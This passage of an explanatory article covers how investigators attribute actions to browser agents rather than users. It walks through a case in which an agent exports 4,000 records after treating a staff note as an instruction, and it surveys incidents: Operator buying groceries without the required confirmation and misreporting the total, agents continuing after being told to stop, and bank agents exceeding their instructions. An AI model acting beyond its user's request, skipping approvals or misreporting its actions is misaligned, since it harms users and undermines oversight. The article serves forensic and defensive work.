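| 14:06:41 | Transcript | The agent opens contact 20913, whose notes include "Export full list before merging" |
| 14:07:10 | Transcript | The agent clicks "Export", and the page shows "Exporting 4,000 records" |
| 14:07:12 | Database log | merge-agent exports 4,000 records on behalf of r.keller |
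| 14:07:13 | Browser history | The download begins |

The actor claim places the export in the agent's session, and the transcript contains the click. Two companies made these records separately, and they match on the action, the time and the number of rows, so it is very unlikely that Keller clicked Export herself. If she had used a cloud agent, a stored signature could have served instead of the actor claim.

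Keller did not ask for an export in any of her prompts, and there is no record that she approved one. The analyst should also check the agent's saved memory for a standing instruction to export. If there is none, the agent either chose to export as part of the merge or followed the note in contact 20913.

The agent read the note 29 seconds before it clicked. That order fits an injection, but the agent might have exported the list anyway. AI Investigations recommends running the model again with one thing changed and treating the results as rates. The analyst could give the same agent a copy of the database with test data, and repeat Keller's request 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. Suppose that the agent exports the list in 14 of the runs with the note (70%) and in one of the runs without it (5%). The share of exports that depended on the note would then be at least:

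```
(0.70 − 0.05) / 0.70 = 0.93
```

This assumes that the test reproduces the original conditions and that the two rates are exact. The analyst can't recreate everything in the agent's context, and forty runs are too few to measure the rates exactly, so "probably" is a fair description of the result.

The database's change history shows that a colleague's account added the note in March, and the colleague remembers writing it as a reminder to make a backup. On this evidence, nobody attacked the company. The agent made the export, probably because it took a note meant for staff as an instruction. Keller neither clicked Export nor asked for the export.

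| Records available | Strongest justified conclusion | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Application log | Someone or something exported the list through Keller's session | All five explanations remain possible |
| Application log and device | The export took place in Keller's browser while her agent was active | Whether Keller or the agent clicked, and why |
| Both, plus the transcript and an actor claim | The agent made the export without a recorded request from Keller, probably because of the note | Whether the agent would have exported the list without the note |

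### Public incidents

There appears to be no public case in which investigators used evidence from an application's log, a device and an agent transcript to show that a local browser agent, rather than its user, acted in a shared session. The closest examples rely mainly on admissions or on the user's description of what happened.

The best-documented purchase involved Operator, an early OpenAI agent with its own remote browser. In a Washington Post column that the NZ Herald republished, Geoffrey Fowler recounts asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He had logged it in to grocery services where his payment cards were saved. While he was away from his computer, his phone alerted him to a purchase on Instacart. OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which should have required his confirmation.

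That admission largely settled who had placed the order. The alert supported Fowler's account, and because Operator used a separate browser, nobody had to distinguish its clicks from his everyday browsing. But Fowler could reconstruct only some of what had happened, and the reason for the purchase remained unclear. Operator also reported the total as $19.68, while the charges Fowler lists add up to $31.43, the figure in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

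In a California lawsuit, some of the evidence about what agents did comes from agents themselves. Capconvert, a search marketing agency, accused its former employee Benjamin Brown of taking trade secrets. The court record contains what seems to be a prompt telling an agent that it had broken its most important rule in February 2026. Brown's stated purpose was to keep his agents out of Capconvert's files. According to a law blog's post, *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets* (2026), another bot disputed that the files had been accessed. The post doesn't settle the question, and according to it, lawyers will probably need many expensive hours to find the answer.

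In July, a magistrate judge found that Brown and his new company had violated a temporary restraining order, as Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports. Brown admitted that his agents had kept using Capconvert's information, but blamed a background process that had continued after he told the agent to stop. The judge rejected the distinction between his actions and the agents', because the order barred him from using any bot that he had developed, trained or prompted with that information. Given Brown's admission and the order's wording, the judge didn't have to work out who had opened which file.

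Other reports contain less evidence. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) relies on what software engineer Chris Boyd said happened after he gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. In ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked as fraudulent charges racked up* (2026), a man traced unexplained charges in euros to his Claude account, but Anthropic said the Claude app had not caused the problem. A stolen account could explain the charges without any action by an agent.

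Banks face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. In October, Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) reported for Axios that unvetted agents were accessing accounts at US banks. According to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026), customers had generally given the agents access and login details, but some agents seemed to go beyond their instructions. Shrivastav (2026) adds in *US Banks Detect Unauthorised AI Agents Inside Customer Accounts* that the banks struggle to tell agents from people and to determine whether an agent has the customer's consent. A bank that can't see a customer's prompts has little direct evidence of whether an agent went beyond them.

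Formal investigations are also rare. As of June 2026, AI Investigations had compiled files on three well-known agent incidents, including the Replit deletion, and had found no published investigation of any of them. Courts may eventually produce more evidence, but after the Ninth Circuit's August ruling on Comet, ComplexDiscovery was still waiting for the first motion to compel someone to hand over an agent's logs.

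### Records to arrange in advance

Ezell and colleagues recommend that agent makers store complete inputs and outputs for an initial period, and for longer when the agent does riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account. NHIMG, an industry site about identities for software, advises logging which user started the task, the exact prompt, the approvals, the type of credential and the agent's browser actions. It warns that attribution becomes fragmented when an agent reuses a person's long-lived cookie across several business systems.

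The employer, the application's vendor and the agent's maker each control some of the necessary records:

| Question | Records that must already exist |
|---|---|
| Which account made the request? | An application log that covers the action and includes a session identifier |
| Which browser or device sent it? | Network addresses and device details, with download records from the browser |
| Did the person or the agent click? | A signature or actor claim saved with the action; a transcript with tool calls and results; a record of who controlled the browser |
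| Did the user ask for it? | Every prompt and approval, where each came from, and what the approval request displayed |
| Did a page cause it? | The text and images that the agent received, its saved memory, and the versions of the model and harness |
| Did someone steal the session? | Login records, the addresses and devices that used the session, and security records from the laptop |

An employer can run a drill to find the gaps in the records. An employee and an agent each export a harmless test report from the same browser, and an analyst who doesn't know who made which export tries to work it out using only the records.
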